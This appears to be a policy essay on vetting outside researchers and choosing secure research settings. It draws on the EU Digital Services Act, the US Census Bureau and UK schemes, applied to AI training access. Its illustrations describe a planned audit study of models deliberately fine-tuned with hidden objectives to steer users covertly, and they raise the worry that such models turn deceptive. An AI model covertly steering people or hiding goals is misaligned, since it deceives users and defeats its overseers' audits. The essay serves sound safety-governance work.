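### How the EU regulator decides

The Digital Services Act gives the decision to a public authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the national coordinators as intermediaries between researchers and platforms, but unlike Social Science One's commission, they can order a company to supply data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how they do this.

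| Step | Who acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The lead researcher | The researcher chooses which data to request |
| Initial assessment | The coordinator in the researcher's country, if the researcher applies there | That coordinator gives only a preliminary view |
| Full assessment | The coordinator in the provider's country | The provider's coordinator |
| Reasoned request | The provider's coordinator | The provider's coordinator, including on the means of access |
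| Amendment request | The provider | The provider's coordinator |
| Mediation | The provider asks for it and pays | The parties may agree; otherwise the coordinator's decision stands |
| Access | The provider | The provider must follow the terms of the request |
| Monitoring | The provider's coordinator | The coordinator can end access |

Suppose a researcher in Amsterdam wants internal data from TikTok, which has its European base in Ireland. She applies through the Commission's online portal, describing the data, why her study needs them and how she would keep them safe. She can apply to the Dutch coordinator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The Dutch coordinator would make an initial assessment and forward the file, but the law firm Matheson stresses that this assessment is only preliminary. Coimisiún na Meán then does the full assessment and decides whether she meets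 the legal conditions. It may consult data protection authorities and outside experts, who must declare that they have no ties to TikTok or to her.

If the researcher qualifies and her application is justified, Coimisiún na Meán sends TikTok a reasoned request. The request sets when access starts and ends and how it is provided, such as by file transfer or through a secure computing environment. TikTok must publish suggestions for how researchers should access its data, but they do not bind the regulator. The regulator also publishes an overview of the request, so later applicants can see what others have obtained.

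TikTok can ask for an amendment on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities. For a claim of vulnerability, the regulator considers how well TikTok has substantiated it, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already reduce the risk. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. Facebook's objections to Social Science One never went before anyone who could decide them in this way.

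If TikTok rejects the regulator's answer, it can request mediation. Coimisiún na Meán may decline to take part, and it may invite the researcher to join. If the talks fail, the regulator's earlier decision stands. TikTok can also go to court at any point. Matheson warns providers that if they think a researcher isn't entitled to any data, they may need to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives.

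Once the dispute is over, TikTok provides the data and the documentation needed to understand them, and tells the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, it has done so. TikTok may not hinder the research by adding its own restrictions on storage or standard analytical tools. The regulator continues to monitor the arrangement and can withdraw access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

This procedure is much stronger than a public complaint by a commission, but the provider still knows more than the researcher or the regulator. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, points out that both have little opportunity to verify a platform's objection to supplying data. The researcher can propose a means of access but has no formal role when the regulator discusses it with the provider. On the industry side, Hogan Lovells' *Who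 gets to see inside?* (2025) reports fears of "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests without a clear research aim.

The procedure was also largely untested when Matheson described it in 2026. Coimisiún na Meán had not yet issued a reasoned request, so it was still unknown how well a regulator could resist a determined provider.

### The advisory body that EDMO proposed

Regulators may lack the expertise to judge a study's scientific merit or a platform's engineering claims. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that studies disinformation, proposed an independent intermediary body to help them. The body could vet researchers, review platform data and their documentation, and mediate disputes. EDMO wanted a working group of sixteen people from platforms, universities and civil society to settle the body's functions, staffing, budget and location within six months.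 Several large platforms had already committed to fund and cooperate with such a body in an EU code of practice on disinformation.

EDMO then piloted the idea, starting in October 2023. Meta, TikTok and regulators from France, Ireland and the Netherlands took part. A scholar acted as the intermediary and commissioned outside reviews of the proposals' data protection, ethics and scientific merit. CASD, a French secure data centre, hosted the data. Tromble and de Vreese (2024) conclude in *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* that an independent intermediary can significantly streamline vetting if the timelines are realistic.

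The pilot is better evidence about vetting than about enforcement. The platforms had agreed in advance which datasets they would provide, so the intermediary never faced a company that refused. Tromble also chaired the pilot and the working group that designed the intermediary, which gives her a stake in its success.

The final rules neither create the body EDMO proposed nor require coordinators to use one. The Commission's draft let coordinators consult "independent advisory mechanisms", as Tech Policy Press reported. The final text lets them consult individual experts instead. For such a body to do the work, someone would still have to fund it and regulators would have to want its advice.

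### What training access would need

An intermediary for training access would need people who understand how developers train large models. If a developer says it can't offer reinforcement fine-tuning on a particular model, an academic panel may not know whether that is an engineering limit or a business decision. Some members should therefore be able to inspect the training systems under a confidentiality agreement, as King and Persily's core members could inspect Facebook's systems. Suitable people would be hard to find, because many with recent experience work for the developers or might want to. Barring panel members from research grants does not address that conflict of interest. A waiting period before they can take a job at the developer would help, but it would also deter some good candidates.

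The intermediary also needs the power to enforce its decisions. A statute would be the best source of that power, as the EU procedure suggests. Without one, the developer could sign a contract that makes the intermediary's choice of projects final, lists the permitted grounds for objection and names an arbitrator. The contract should penalize the developer for withholding access without a valid ground, because Social Science One had no such penalty. If the developer stops a training run for safety reasons, the intermediary should decide whether the run can resume.

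Funding is the remaining problem. Foundation grants kept Facebook's money out of the research, but the foundations could leave when the project went badly. A public regulator depends on its budget. King and Persily suggested that a company might instead pay into an independent trust, which would distribute the money without giving the company a say. For training access, such a trust should cover researchers' staff as well as computing. Wagner observed that the academics in the 2020 studies could refuse Meta's money because they had other resources for research assistants and a public relations firm, and that many researchers elsewhere lack such resources.

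Existing and proposed AI bodies cover only parts of this. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They have technical staff and public money, but their role in those agreements doesn't include choosing which academics may train the models. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed could learn a lot from inside the companies, as Wagner did at Meta, but that promise doesn't give them authority over other researchers' access.

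The 2024 open letter that accompanied the safe-harbor proposal came closer to Social Science One. Its signatories asked AI companies to have independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, so that the companies would not simply choose their own evaluators. This would improve selection, but the reviewers would still need a way to make a reluctant company provide access. The nonprofit OpenMined offers a possible part of the infrastructure in *DSA Article 40 after EDMO*, which recommends running researchers' code next to a platform's data, with automatic logging and checks on the results. OpenMined is promoting its own tools for platform data, but an intermediary could probably adapt the approach to training jobs on a developer's machines.

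*Illustration.* The professor, the doctoral student and the nonprofit researcher want an outside panel to approve their study, because a low detection rate could embarrass the developer. The developer objects that a model trained to steer users covertly might become deceptive in other ways. It asks to keep the tuned models on its servers, and the panel agrees, since the team doesn't want the weights. The developer also asks to choose the planted objectives. The panel refuses, because the audits only work if the auditors can't learn the answers from the company. The contract makes that refusal final unless the developer takes it to the arbitrator. An engineer on the panel checks that the 20 runs are technically possible before the team begins.

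## Vetting people and projects

An intermediary with the power to approve applications still needs rules for deciding whether it can trust the applicant and whether the programme should allow the project. The two answers can differ, because a scrupulous researcher may propose a study that is too dangerous to run, and someone who has broken an earlier agreement may propose a harmless one. *Appendix C*, the US government's list of criteria for applications to its statistical agencies, separates the review of the applicant from the review of the project, which covers the study's merits. For applicants, reviewers check identity, position and skills, and confirm that the person has completed training, signed the necessary agreements and, if the agency requires it, had a background investigation.

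### How the Census Bureau clears a person

An outside researcher can apply for Special Sworn Status only after the Census Bureau has approved her project, because the approval shows that she needs the clearance. She submits fingerprints and a notarised document and completes online training. She then lists her past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and references, and attends an interview. The Census Bureau does the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for federal clearances, does the final one.

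Foreign nationals can get the status, although their applications take longer. Every applicant, including US citizens, must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months and be affiliated with a US-based institution. An American who has just returned from three years of teaching in London therefore does not qualify.

After approval, researchers must keep living in the US until the project ends and may never work on it from overseas. If they work abroad for three months or more, even for the same employer, the Bureau suspends their status and they have to reapply when they return.

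Breaking the lifelong oath is a crime. Under Section 214 of Title 13, anyone who has sworn the oath and then discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison or both (OpenJurist, *13 USC 214*). This applies even after they leave the job through which they learned the information. Congress extended the offence to sworn outsiders in 1976 and raised the maximum fine from $1,000, according to the amendment notes on GovInfo. A permanent duty makes sense for this material because a researcher could remember a company's sales figures and repeat them years later.

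### Britain's accredited researchers

Britain asks less about a researcher's past. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities disclose de-identified data for research in the public interest, provided the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researchers, the project and the organisation hosting the data. A researcher needs accreditation only once every five years and can then work on any accredited project that lists her. By summer 2026 the scheme had accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects in 12 hosting environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new criteria.

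The UK Government's 2018 criteria require researchers to have either a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. Researchers must also take any training the authority requires, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. The consultation closing on 23 October 2026 proposes to accept degrees with other kinds of research training, or two years of applied research. Neither version requires fingerprints or a minimum period of past residence.

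Someone who doesn't yet have the skills can get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. The Census Bureau similarly asks doctoral students to name their main adviser as a co-investigator, and recommends that the adviser get Special Sworn Status too.

The British scheme also covers peer reviewers who want to see the underlying data before a paper comes out. They must meet the same conditions as the researchers and can't use the provisional route. Training access will need similar rules for reviewers, because they may reasonably want to query a tuned model themselves before believing what a paper reports about it.

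Britain does restrict where people work. The Office for National Statistics' *Accessing the Secure Research Service* forbids access to the service from outside the UK "in all circumstances". The UK Statistics Authority proposes requiring every host to block overseas users and take reasonable steps to detect people who disguise their location with a virtual private network.

The British arrangement suits programmes with many small projects. A researcher's record doesn't change much between experiments, so reviewers can spend their time on the new proposal.

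### The seven conditions of Article 40(8)

The DSA uses a single list of conditions to vet both applicants and their projects for access to non-public data. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must show that they can meet the data's security and confidentiality requirements, and that the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU and assessing measures against them. Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable period after the research ends.

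Vetted status covers only the data and research described in the application, and researchers must apply separately for each service. A researcher comparing TikTok with YouTube therefore has to show her affiliation and funding twice. The Irish regulator encourages EU applicants to start with the coordinator in their own country, because judging whether an organisation counts as a research organisation or is commercially independent can require local knowledge.

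Public-data access has fewer conditions. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, applicants need neither an affiliation with a research institution nor a commitment to publish. But the platform runs the application process and has much more discretion over it. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 27 respondents had used a platform's existing access programme. Only two had received all the data they requested, sixteen had received part of it, and nine had received none. These numbers are small and don't show whether the platforms had good reasons, but they suggest that having fewer eligibility conditions doesn't help much if the provider applies them.

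The publication commitment is worth copying. It stops a researcher from withholding an inconvenient result, and she could cite it if the developer suggested doing so.

### What the Census Bureau asks of a project

The Census Bureau judges proposals on seven criteria:

1. The project has a statistical purpose.
2. Its use of the data is consistent with Title 13, the Privacy Act and the Bureau's agreements with data suppliers.
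3. It benefits the Bureau's own programmes.
4. Its methods protect the identity of the people and firms in the data.
5. It needs restricted data because public data cannot answer the question.
6. The team can finish it with the methods, time, expertise, data and facilities available.
7. It supports the Bureau's ability to maintain public trust.

At least two subject specialists review each proposal, and other staff check policy, disclosure risk and whether the data exist.

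The fifth criterion transfers easily to AI. A team that wants to train a closed model should explain why it can't use a model with downloadable weights or buy the fine-tuning it needs as an ordinary customer. Some teams could do one of these, which would free a place for another team. The sixth criterion is also useful, as long as whoever judges feasibility doesn't work for a developer that would rather refuse access.

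The public trust criterion is much harder to transfer to AI developers. *Appendix C* lets an agency refuse a project that may endanger its ability to carry out its mission or collect data. Statistical agencies have good reason to worry about this, because their surveys depend on households and firms being willing to answer. But even for them, the criterion leaves a lot to the agency's judgement. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) say that the Bureau might not approve studies of sensitive topics or populations, and that proposals should avoid specific policy recommendations. A developer with the same rules could turn down any study that might make customers trust it less, which would include most studies of whether its safety measures work.

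### Should a project have to benefit the provider?

The benefit requirement comes from the law. Section 23 of Title 13 allows the Bureau to use temporary staff from outside, including employees of private organisations, to assist with its own work if they swear to keep the data confidential. Outside researchers get access on that basis, so their proposals must show that the predominant purpose of the research is likely to benefit the Bureau's programmes.

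The guidelines list thirteen kinds of benefit. Researchers might find errors in an industry classification, for example, or develop a better way to account for people who don't answer a survey. Some projects have compared outside records of mergers with the Bureau's register of businesses and reported the mismatches to its staff.

Most proposals, however, rely on the eleventh kind of benefit, preparing population estimates and describing the characteristics of the population. Coefficients that summarise how groups behave count, so an ordinary finding in economics or sociology can qualify, and the rule is looser in practice than it sounds. Meeting it still takes researchers time, because every project must produce at least one technical report and one working paper. Projects that use federal tax information must offer at least two kinds of benefit. The second is most often work connected to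 the Bureau's survey planning and processing, such as an analysis of the data itself.

*Appendix C* applies the benefit criterion only "where the law requires" it. No comparable law requires AI developers to ask how a study will benefit them, so a developer would be adopting the criterion by choice. Its effect would depend on who interpreted it. If "benefit" meant helping the company build better products, a project on more efficient training would meet the criterion more easily than a comparison that favoured a competitor. If a study found the developer's audits unreliable, the safety team might consider that a benefit and the communications department might not.

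The requirement still has some merit, because engineers who support outside projects will probably be more helpful if they learn something useful from them. But a developer can get most of that by asking every team for a technical report on its methods and any faults it found in the training service. The developer can make the report a condition of access without using a project's expected benefit to decide whether to admit it.

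Britain has the better approval test. Projects under the Digital Economy Act must serve the public interest, and one accepted way to do so is to "replicate, validate, challenge or review" existing research, including official statistics. The government therefore grants access to researchers who want to check its own figures. An AI programme could likewise accept testing a developer's published safety claims as a purpose in its own right.

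Any test of purpose will influence what people propose. Albert and Leerssen's *Workshop Report* describes a March 2025 workshop where researchers preparing for Article 40 asked whether fitting their proposals to regulators' priorities would compromise their independence. Regulators aren't formally allowed to rank valid applications by topic, but participants expected politics to influence the process anyway. Publishing a list of accepted purposes before applications open would at least make it harder to change the priorities after seeing who has applied.

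### Who answers for a breach

American law makes sworn individuals criminally liable for disclosure. The Census Bureau can also revoke a researcher's status and end her access to the project and the whole network if she breaks the conditions of her clearance, including the residence rule.

In Britain, the UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) requires the researcher's institution to countersign the agreement for the most sensitive data, through an authorised signatory such as a university's contracts office. Penalties for researchers range from retraining, through temporary and permanent suspension, to loss of research funding, civil action and prosecution. Disclosing personal information that the Office for National Statistics holds can lead to up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

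Under this policy, the service may be more lenient with users who promptly report and correct an unintentional breach. The statistics office has told users that it will always seek prosecution for breaches of its confidentiality law, unless the person disclosed the information unintentionally and reported it, or had an unambiguous defence of reasonable belief. This leniency seems sensible, since a provider can contain a leak faster if the person responsible isn't afraid to report it.

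Under British accreditation, a project can also continue with its other researchers if one of them loses her accreditation. An independent panel receives a report on the case and advises the Authority on whether to withdraw accreditation, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*. Researchers can appeal.

The Netherlands puts more weight on the institution. It must obtain an authorisation before any of its researchers can start a project, and it bears ultimate responsibility for compliance. Statistics Netherlands' *Policy framework of the Action Policy* (2025) grades violations by severity:

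| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minor | Failing to report a lost password or login token immediately |
| Serious | Photographing data on the screen; letting an unauthorised person work in the system |
| Very serious | Causing a breach of personal data |

The agency keeps violations on record for three years and treats repeated ones more severely. In the worst cases it can revoke the institution's authorisation, so one careless team could cause all its colleagues to lose access. That gives a university a strong reason to supervise its researchers, but it may also make the university reluctant to sponsor anyone it doesn't know well.

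Scales of penalties don't show how often people break the rules or get caught. In the Cambridge Analytica case, the best-known breach by an academic in this history, Aleksandr Kogan already had a university post and an agreement with Facebook, so checking his affiliation and requiring his signature would not have stopped him. The breach was possible because he had his own copy of the data.

For training access, the researcher and an institution should both sign. A developer can't create a criminal offence by contract, but it can suspend access and claim damages. The contract should cap those damages at an amount a small nonprofit can insure against, because otherwise only large universities will dare to sign. It should also set out a graded scale of penalties in advance, so that reporting a stolen password a day late carries a lighter penalty than trying to copy the model's weights. Since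 the developer may be the subject of the research, the intermediary should decide on any penalty longer than a short emergency suspension.

### Whom the rules keep out

Researchers abroad have the most trouble getting access. The American and British rules exclude them from direct access however good their record is. The Census Bureau lets a team list collaborators who won't use the facility, but those collaborators can see only results that reviewers have cleared. The Netherlands appears to allow remote work from other countries that adhere to the EU's GDPR, such as Belgium or Spain, since it treats logging in from a country that doesn't as a serious violation.

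The DSA's seven conditions include no comparable residence test. Coimisiún na Meán advises researchers outside the European Economic Area to prepare for EU privacy law, so it evidently expects some of them to apply. They may also request data about other countries if they can explain why they need those data to study a risk in the EU.

Nonprofits are in a less certain position. A US-based nonprofit can probably provide the affiliation the Census Bureau requires, since the law refers to private organisations in general. Under Article 40(8), a nonprofit must qualify as a research organisation, which will be easier for an institute that mainly does research than for a campaign group. Albert and Leerssen write that civil society organisations can fall within the scheme. But some at the workshop said their funding comes project by project, which makes it hard to plan for a long application.

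Affiliation requirements tend to exclude journalists and independent researchers, so these rules don't need to name them. British accreditation looks more open to individuals because its criteria for researchers cover skills, not employers. But an independent researcher who wants the UK Data Service's most sensitive data needs an institution to countersign. The service's ban on commercial use of those data might also exclude a newspaper, because it covers research with a direct objective of generating revenue.

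The Irish survey gives some idea of who wants access. Coimisiún na Meán circulated it through research networks between March and May 2025 and received 116 responses.

| Respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Universities or academic institutions | 82% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 12% |
| Independent researchers, private sector and government employees | 6% |
| Based outside the EU | 27% |
| With access to a secure processing environment | 39% |
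| With access to legal or contractual services | 74% |

The regulator asked recipients to pass the survey on, so people outside the established networks are probably underrepresented. Even among these mostly academic respondents, fewer than half had the kind of secure facility that sensitive requests may require. A third saw a lack of infrastructure and legal resources as a barrier, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Formal eligibility is of limited use to researchers who can't afford a lawyer for a dispute with the company.

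These exclusions would do more damage in AI safety than in economics. Much research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, is done outside universities, by nonprofits or independent researchers. An affiliation rule designed for professors could exclude some of the people most able to use the access.

It would add some security in return. An employer can confirm a researcher's identity, provide legal support and discipline her if she breaks the rules. Residence gives investigators a local history to check and keeps her within reach of the courts. For census data that is a reasonable tradeoff, because nobody can take back a secret once a researcher has read it and left the country.

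A residence requirement is harder to justify for training access, at least if the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log every training job and switch off a tuned model wherever its maker lives, and three years of past residence would be weak evidence of whether someone will misuse the model. Some risks would remain. For example, a researcher could still learn how to remove a model's safeguards and pass the method on. The programme can address such risks better by examining the project closely than by excluding everyone abroad. For the most hazardous projects, it can adopt parts of the vetting used for dangerous materials and cyber tools.

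An intermediary could also serve as the institution for researchers without one. It would check their identity and references, sign the agreement alongside them and provide legal help. This would cost money, and the intermediary would have to turn down people it couldn't vouch for, but it seems better than asking independent researchers to find a professor willing to vouch for them.

### Criteria for training access

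Read strictly, the commercial independence condition in Article 40(8) could exclude many AI researchers, who may have worked for a developer or accepted its computing credits. The serious conflicts are financial stakes in the developer under study or in one of its competitors. Researchers should disclose other ties publicly so that readers can judge them.

| Existing criterion | Decision | Rule for training access |
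|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Keep | Check each person once and renew after five years |
| Skills and training | Keep | Accept research experience in place of a degree; let newcomers work under supervision |
| Background investigation | Change | Require it only for hazardous projects |
| Past residence | Drop | |
| Location during the project | Change | Allow remote work from countries where the contract is enforceable and the law permits access |
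| Institutional affiliation | Change | Accept nonprofits, and let the intermediary sponsor people without an institution |
| Lifelong oath with criminal penalties | Change | Use a contract with graded penalties and capped damages |
| Commercial independence | Change | Exclude people with a stake in the developer or a competitor; publish other ties |
| Disclosed funding | Keep | Include free computing and staff time |
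| Data security | Change | Protect login details, training files and access to tuned models |
| Statistical purpose or study of systemic risk | Change | Allow safety research on a published list of purposes; exclude product development |
| Legal use of data | Keep | Apply it to the examples the team uses for training |
| Demonstrated need | Keep | Explain why an open model or ordinary customer access is not enough |
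| Feasibility | Keep | Let the intermediary's engineers judge it |
| Benefit to the provider | Drop | Require a public interest and a technical report to the developer |
| Public trust in the provider | Drop | |
| No policy recommendations | Drop | |
| Protection of confidential information in results | Change | Review results for personal data and dangerous methods |
| Free publication | Keep | Include failed experiments |

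A developer will object most to losing the public-trust criterion, because it could no longer refuse a study over how the result might look. The developer could still object that a project is dangerous or infeasible, and the intermediary would then ask for evidence.

*Illustration.* The Census Bureau's rules would bar the doctoral student from working directly with the tuned models because the student lives abroad. Under the rules in the table, the panel checks the student's identity and allows remote login, with the professor as supervisor. The professor's university signs for both of them. The nonprofit signs for its own researcher and discloses that it once accepted computing credits from a competitor of the developer. The panel publishes this disclosure with the approval. The team explains that a downloadable model can't show whether audits work on this closed model. The developer asks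 what it gains from 20 deliberately compromised models. The team promises a technical report on which audits failed and why, but the panel approves the study because it tests a published safety claim.

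## Choosing where the research is done

A strict research setting can let approved researchers see more sensitive material, but it limits their tools and makes it harder for some people to take part. The setting also determines how much of the research the provider can see. That matters much more when researchers use a company's own systems to find out whether the company is causing harm than when economists use census records to study wages.

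### Inside a census room

All the FSRDCs connect to one secure server. Each approved project has its own space there, so a researcher in Boston and a colleague in Wisconsin can work on the same files from their local centers. Since they can't use mobile phones or the internet, they message each other through an application inside the project space. The Census Bureau trains researchers in the security rules on their first day and every year after that.

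Researchers can bring in their own records about people and link them to the Bureau's. The Bureau uses names, birth dates and addresses to match the records, then gives each person a code that researchers can use to link the files. Every owner of the outside data must sign an agreement, and the files typically take about six weeks to appear in the system after the Bureau receives them. This is slow, but it lets researchers working in a sealed room use more than the provider's own data.

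The Bureau runs the server and must clear any result or code before it leaves, so it can learn a good deal about each project. This is less of a problem than it would be at a company, because most of the research is about the population or the economy, not the Bureau.

### Remote access to census data

Some researchers can later work from home or their office. A Census Bureau project qualifies if it uses only data held under Title 13, the census law, but not if it uses federal tax information, which comes under Title 26, or files that mix the two. The Bureau doesn't explain the exclusion in its guidance. A likely reason is that tax records carry the tax code's own confidentiality rules, so the Bureau can't allow remote access to them by itself. Whoever supplied the data must also agree to remote access, and some agencies have chosen not to take part.

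New researchers must start inside the facility even if their data qualify for off-site use. This lets staff see how each researcher works before relying on them to follow the rules unsupervised.

One restricted file can therefore mean that a whole project has to be done in the room. A programme for AI models could avoid this by splitting projects. A team with nineteen harmless training runs and one hazardous run would then need the strict setting only for the hazardous one.

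### Facebook's environment for link data

Facebook built a secure portal for the Social Science One dataset on shared web addresses. Researchers had to attend a training session before using it, and they connected through a virtual private network with two-factor login. The company also tested a cap on the number of queries, because repeated queries can defeat differential privacy. If a system adds fresh noise to each answer, someone who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers cuts the typical error to a tenth.

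The tables that researchers eventually received store figures with the noise already added, so repeating a query doesn't reduce it. The tables, described in Meta's *Private environment data tables*, let a researcher look up roughly how many women over 65 in one country clicked on a particular news story in a given month, but not what any one of them did. The dataset now runs to October 2022, according to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*.

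By 2022 Meta let researchers download raw data from a "public" environment but not from a "private" one, which held the noisy tables. Meta's *Policy guide* allowed them to take results out of the private environment only by copying and pasting. Facebook used looser settings for less sensitive material. In 2019 it gave the first grantees direct access to interfaces for public posts and political advertisements while they waited for the link data.

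### Two ways into the Meta Content Library

The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, covers public posts on Meta's platforms. Researchers who want to analyse it with their own code can use either Meta's Secure Research Environment or an enclave run by SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan. Everyone on a team must use the same one. The comparison below draws mainly on Meta's *Secure computing platforms*, which warns that features may change.

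| | Michigan enclave | Meta's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Through a remote desktop | Through a secure browser |
| Languages | Python, R and Stata | Python, R and Stata |
| Bringing in code | SOMAR reviews uploaded files | Researchers paste it in |
| Taking out results | Staff review them and can approve tables and summary statistics | Automatic export of code and charts, without tables or summary statistics |
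| Removing old data | Researchers delete posts that Meta has removed, every 180 days | Meta clears outputs and local files every month |

Meta expected to add a review of other outputs to its own environment in early 2026, which would ease the export limit.

Bruns (2026), in *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations*, describes the Michigan enclave as slow and clunky. Users log in to one virtual machine and connect from there to a second before they can open the notebook where they write code. He found Meta's version much easier to use, with more software available, but its monthly deletion of data makes long studies harder. In *Data deletion*, Meta advises researchers to rerun their queries each month, since their code is kept. However, they can retrieve only 500,000 records in any seven days, according to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, so a researcher can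 build up at most about 2.5 million records before the next deletion. Meta exempts approved projects on systemic risks in the EU from the deletion rule, so European law seems to have improved the setting even for researchers who never file a formal request.

Both environments suit some kinds of research better than others. Bruns and Vodden, who study digital media at Queensland University of Technology, point out that they effectively exclude researchers who can't program. A team that wants to label a few hundred posts by hand usually can't export them, label them elsewhere and bring them back. Researchers also have difficulty comparing platforms, because they can't move data from one company's environment into another's. Meta's guidance bars uploading datasets alongside Content Library data, although its newer terms provide for some uploads. Bruns calls the result "hostile architecture",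 but says the library's team is responsive and has limited power to change it.

### Who can see the researcher's code and queries

A company that runs the environment can usually see what happens in it. Meta has to count each researcher's records to enforce the weekly limit, and its software processes the notebooks to delete and export material. The main terms Meta published in December 2025 contain no specific promise that its staff won't look at researchers' code or queries, though this doesn't mean that anyone there does. The terms also let Meta end a researcher's access at any time "for any or no reason".

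Earlier researchers had somewhat more protection. Under the *Research Data Agreement*, the 2019 contract for Social Science One, Facebook could suspend access immediately for a breach but otherwise had to give 30 days' notice to end the agreement. Facebook could also audit researchers' compliance. It was reasonable to want that power after Cambridge Analytica, but an audit could also reveal what a team was working on.

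A company that can see a researcher's queries could infer her hypothesis long before she publishes. If she repeatedly retrieved posts about self-harm that teenagers might see, the company could prepare a rebuttal or change its recommendation system halfway through the study. Even if it did neither, she might avoid an awkward question because she thought somebody was watching.

Moving the work to a university only partly hides it from the platform. SOMAR reviews the code that researchers upload to the Michigan enclave, but their programs still query a database that Meta supplies. Meta can therefore probably see what they search for, even if it can't see what they do with the results. To hide the queries as well, the outside host would need its own copy of the data.

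The provider still needs some logs, since it can't investigate a leak without knowing who opened which file. The host could keep the full record and give the provider only security alerts and, after an incident, the relevant entries.

The terms also prohibit using Meta's research tools "for benchmarking purposes". An AI developer that copied this clause could stop researchers from comparing the safety of its model with that of a competitor's.

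### What a European regulator can order

Under the delegated act, the coordinator in the provider's country chooses the setting case by case. The provider's suggestions aren't binding, but Hogan Lovells notes that they may influence the decision.

In the European Commission's examples, a coordinator can order a platform to send the data to the researcher through a suitable interface, with appropriate storage at the researcher's end. The coordinator can instead order the platform to put the data in a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where researchers analyse them without receiving a copy. The coordinator can also order some other arrangement that the platform sets up or facilitates.

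If the coordinator chooses a secure environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator:

- limits the risk of unauthorised reading, copying or removal of data;
- gives each researcher an individual login that opens only the data in the request;
- keeps logs that identify users for as long as an audit of the work might need them;
- supplies enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether these measures work.

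The requirement for computing power is easy to overlook. According to Meta's *Overview*, an account in its environment comes with a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for most statistics and for running a small language model, but not for a study that needs a large model to classify millions of videos. A regulator could require more computing power than this.

The delegated act requires logs but sets no rule on who may read them. If the platform runs the environment, the regulator should settle this in the reasoned request, which can include organisational and legal conditions as well as technical ones.

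### Four settings for training access

In all these regimes, researchers mostly analyse data the provider holds. A researcher who trains a model also supplies her own training data, which may reveal the whole purpose of the study. Anyone designing a training access program therefore has to decide who holds the training files as well as who holds the weights.

| Setting | Weights | Training data | Logs | Closest precedent |
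|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning interface | Developer's machines | Developer's machines, after upload | Developer | Google's commercial service |
| Account on the developer's cluster | Developer's machines, within reach of the researcher's code | Developer's machines | Developer, with copies to the intermediary if the contract requires it | Meta's environment, for data |
| Secure site run by a third party | A copy at the site | The site | Site operator | The Michigan enclave, for data |
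| Hardware-isolated computation | Encrypted outside the protected hardware | Encrypted outside the protected hardware | Whatever both sides agree to record | None in the three older regimes |

The fine-tuning interface is the most proven option, because companies have sold it to ordinary customers. The researcher never gets access to the weights, but she also has little control over the training and can't look inside the model. Those limits are acceptable for a study of how a model behaves after tuning, but not for one that must measure how its internal workings change.

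An account on the developer's cluster, the linked machines on which it trains models, would let a researcher run her own training code and inspect the model's internal activity. Her code could also read the weights, so the developer would have to block internet access and control what leaves the cluster much as the Census Bureau does. It would need to contain any model that can act on other computer systems, too. Meta's environment shows that a company can host outsiders' code on machines it controls, but those outsiders work with public posts, and the theft of a model would harm its developer far more than a leak of those posts would harm Meta.

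A third-party site would give researchers more privacy from the developer but, as with the Michigan enclave, it matters what the site holds. If it only passes training files to the developer's interface, the developer can still read them. To prevent this, the site needs a copy of the weights, which makes it a target for thieves and the developer dependent on someone else's security. Pilots have tested third-party hosting with data. CASD, the French centre that took part in EDMO's pilot, is also working with Meta to let selected pilot researchers analyse Instagram data from consenting participants in their studies. The nearest commercial case for AI is Amazon's Bedrock, where customers could tune one of Anthropic's models on Amazon's platform. However, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so that arrangement is weak evidence that a developer would trust a university.

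Hardware isolation is meant to reduce how much either side has to trust the operator. The processor keeps a job's memory encrypted, so even the machine's administrator can't normally read it. Before training starts, the processor produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The developer checks the statement and releases the key to the weights, and the researcher does the same for her training files. The job then runs, and the agreed software controls what comes out. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software they approved, and security researchers have found flaws in such hardware. Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, allows computation on data without decrypting them, but it is far too slow for training a large model.

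OpenMined's plan to bring researchers' code to platform data, with signed records of each run, has a similar aim but is still a proposal. Before a programme promises hardware isolation, it should run a complete training job on a model of the size researchers will use. Success with a small model wouldn't show that the method is practical for a frontier model.

Developers may have to build some secure access anyway. An EU regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers the technical means by which they must give the European Commission access to general-purpose AI models for official evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation does not cover training by academic researchers, but a developer could reuse what it builds to support such training.

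A physical room would add little in most cases, because it stops people from photographing or copying what they read, and nobody can memorise billions of parameters. A room makes more sense when a project exposes secrets a person could remember, such as the developer's training methods.

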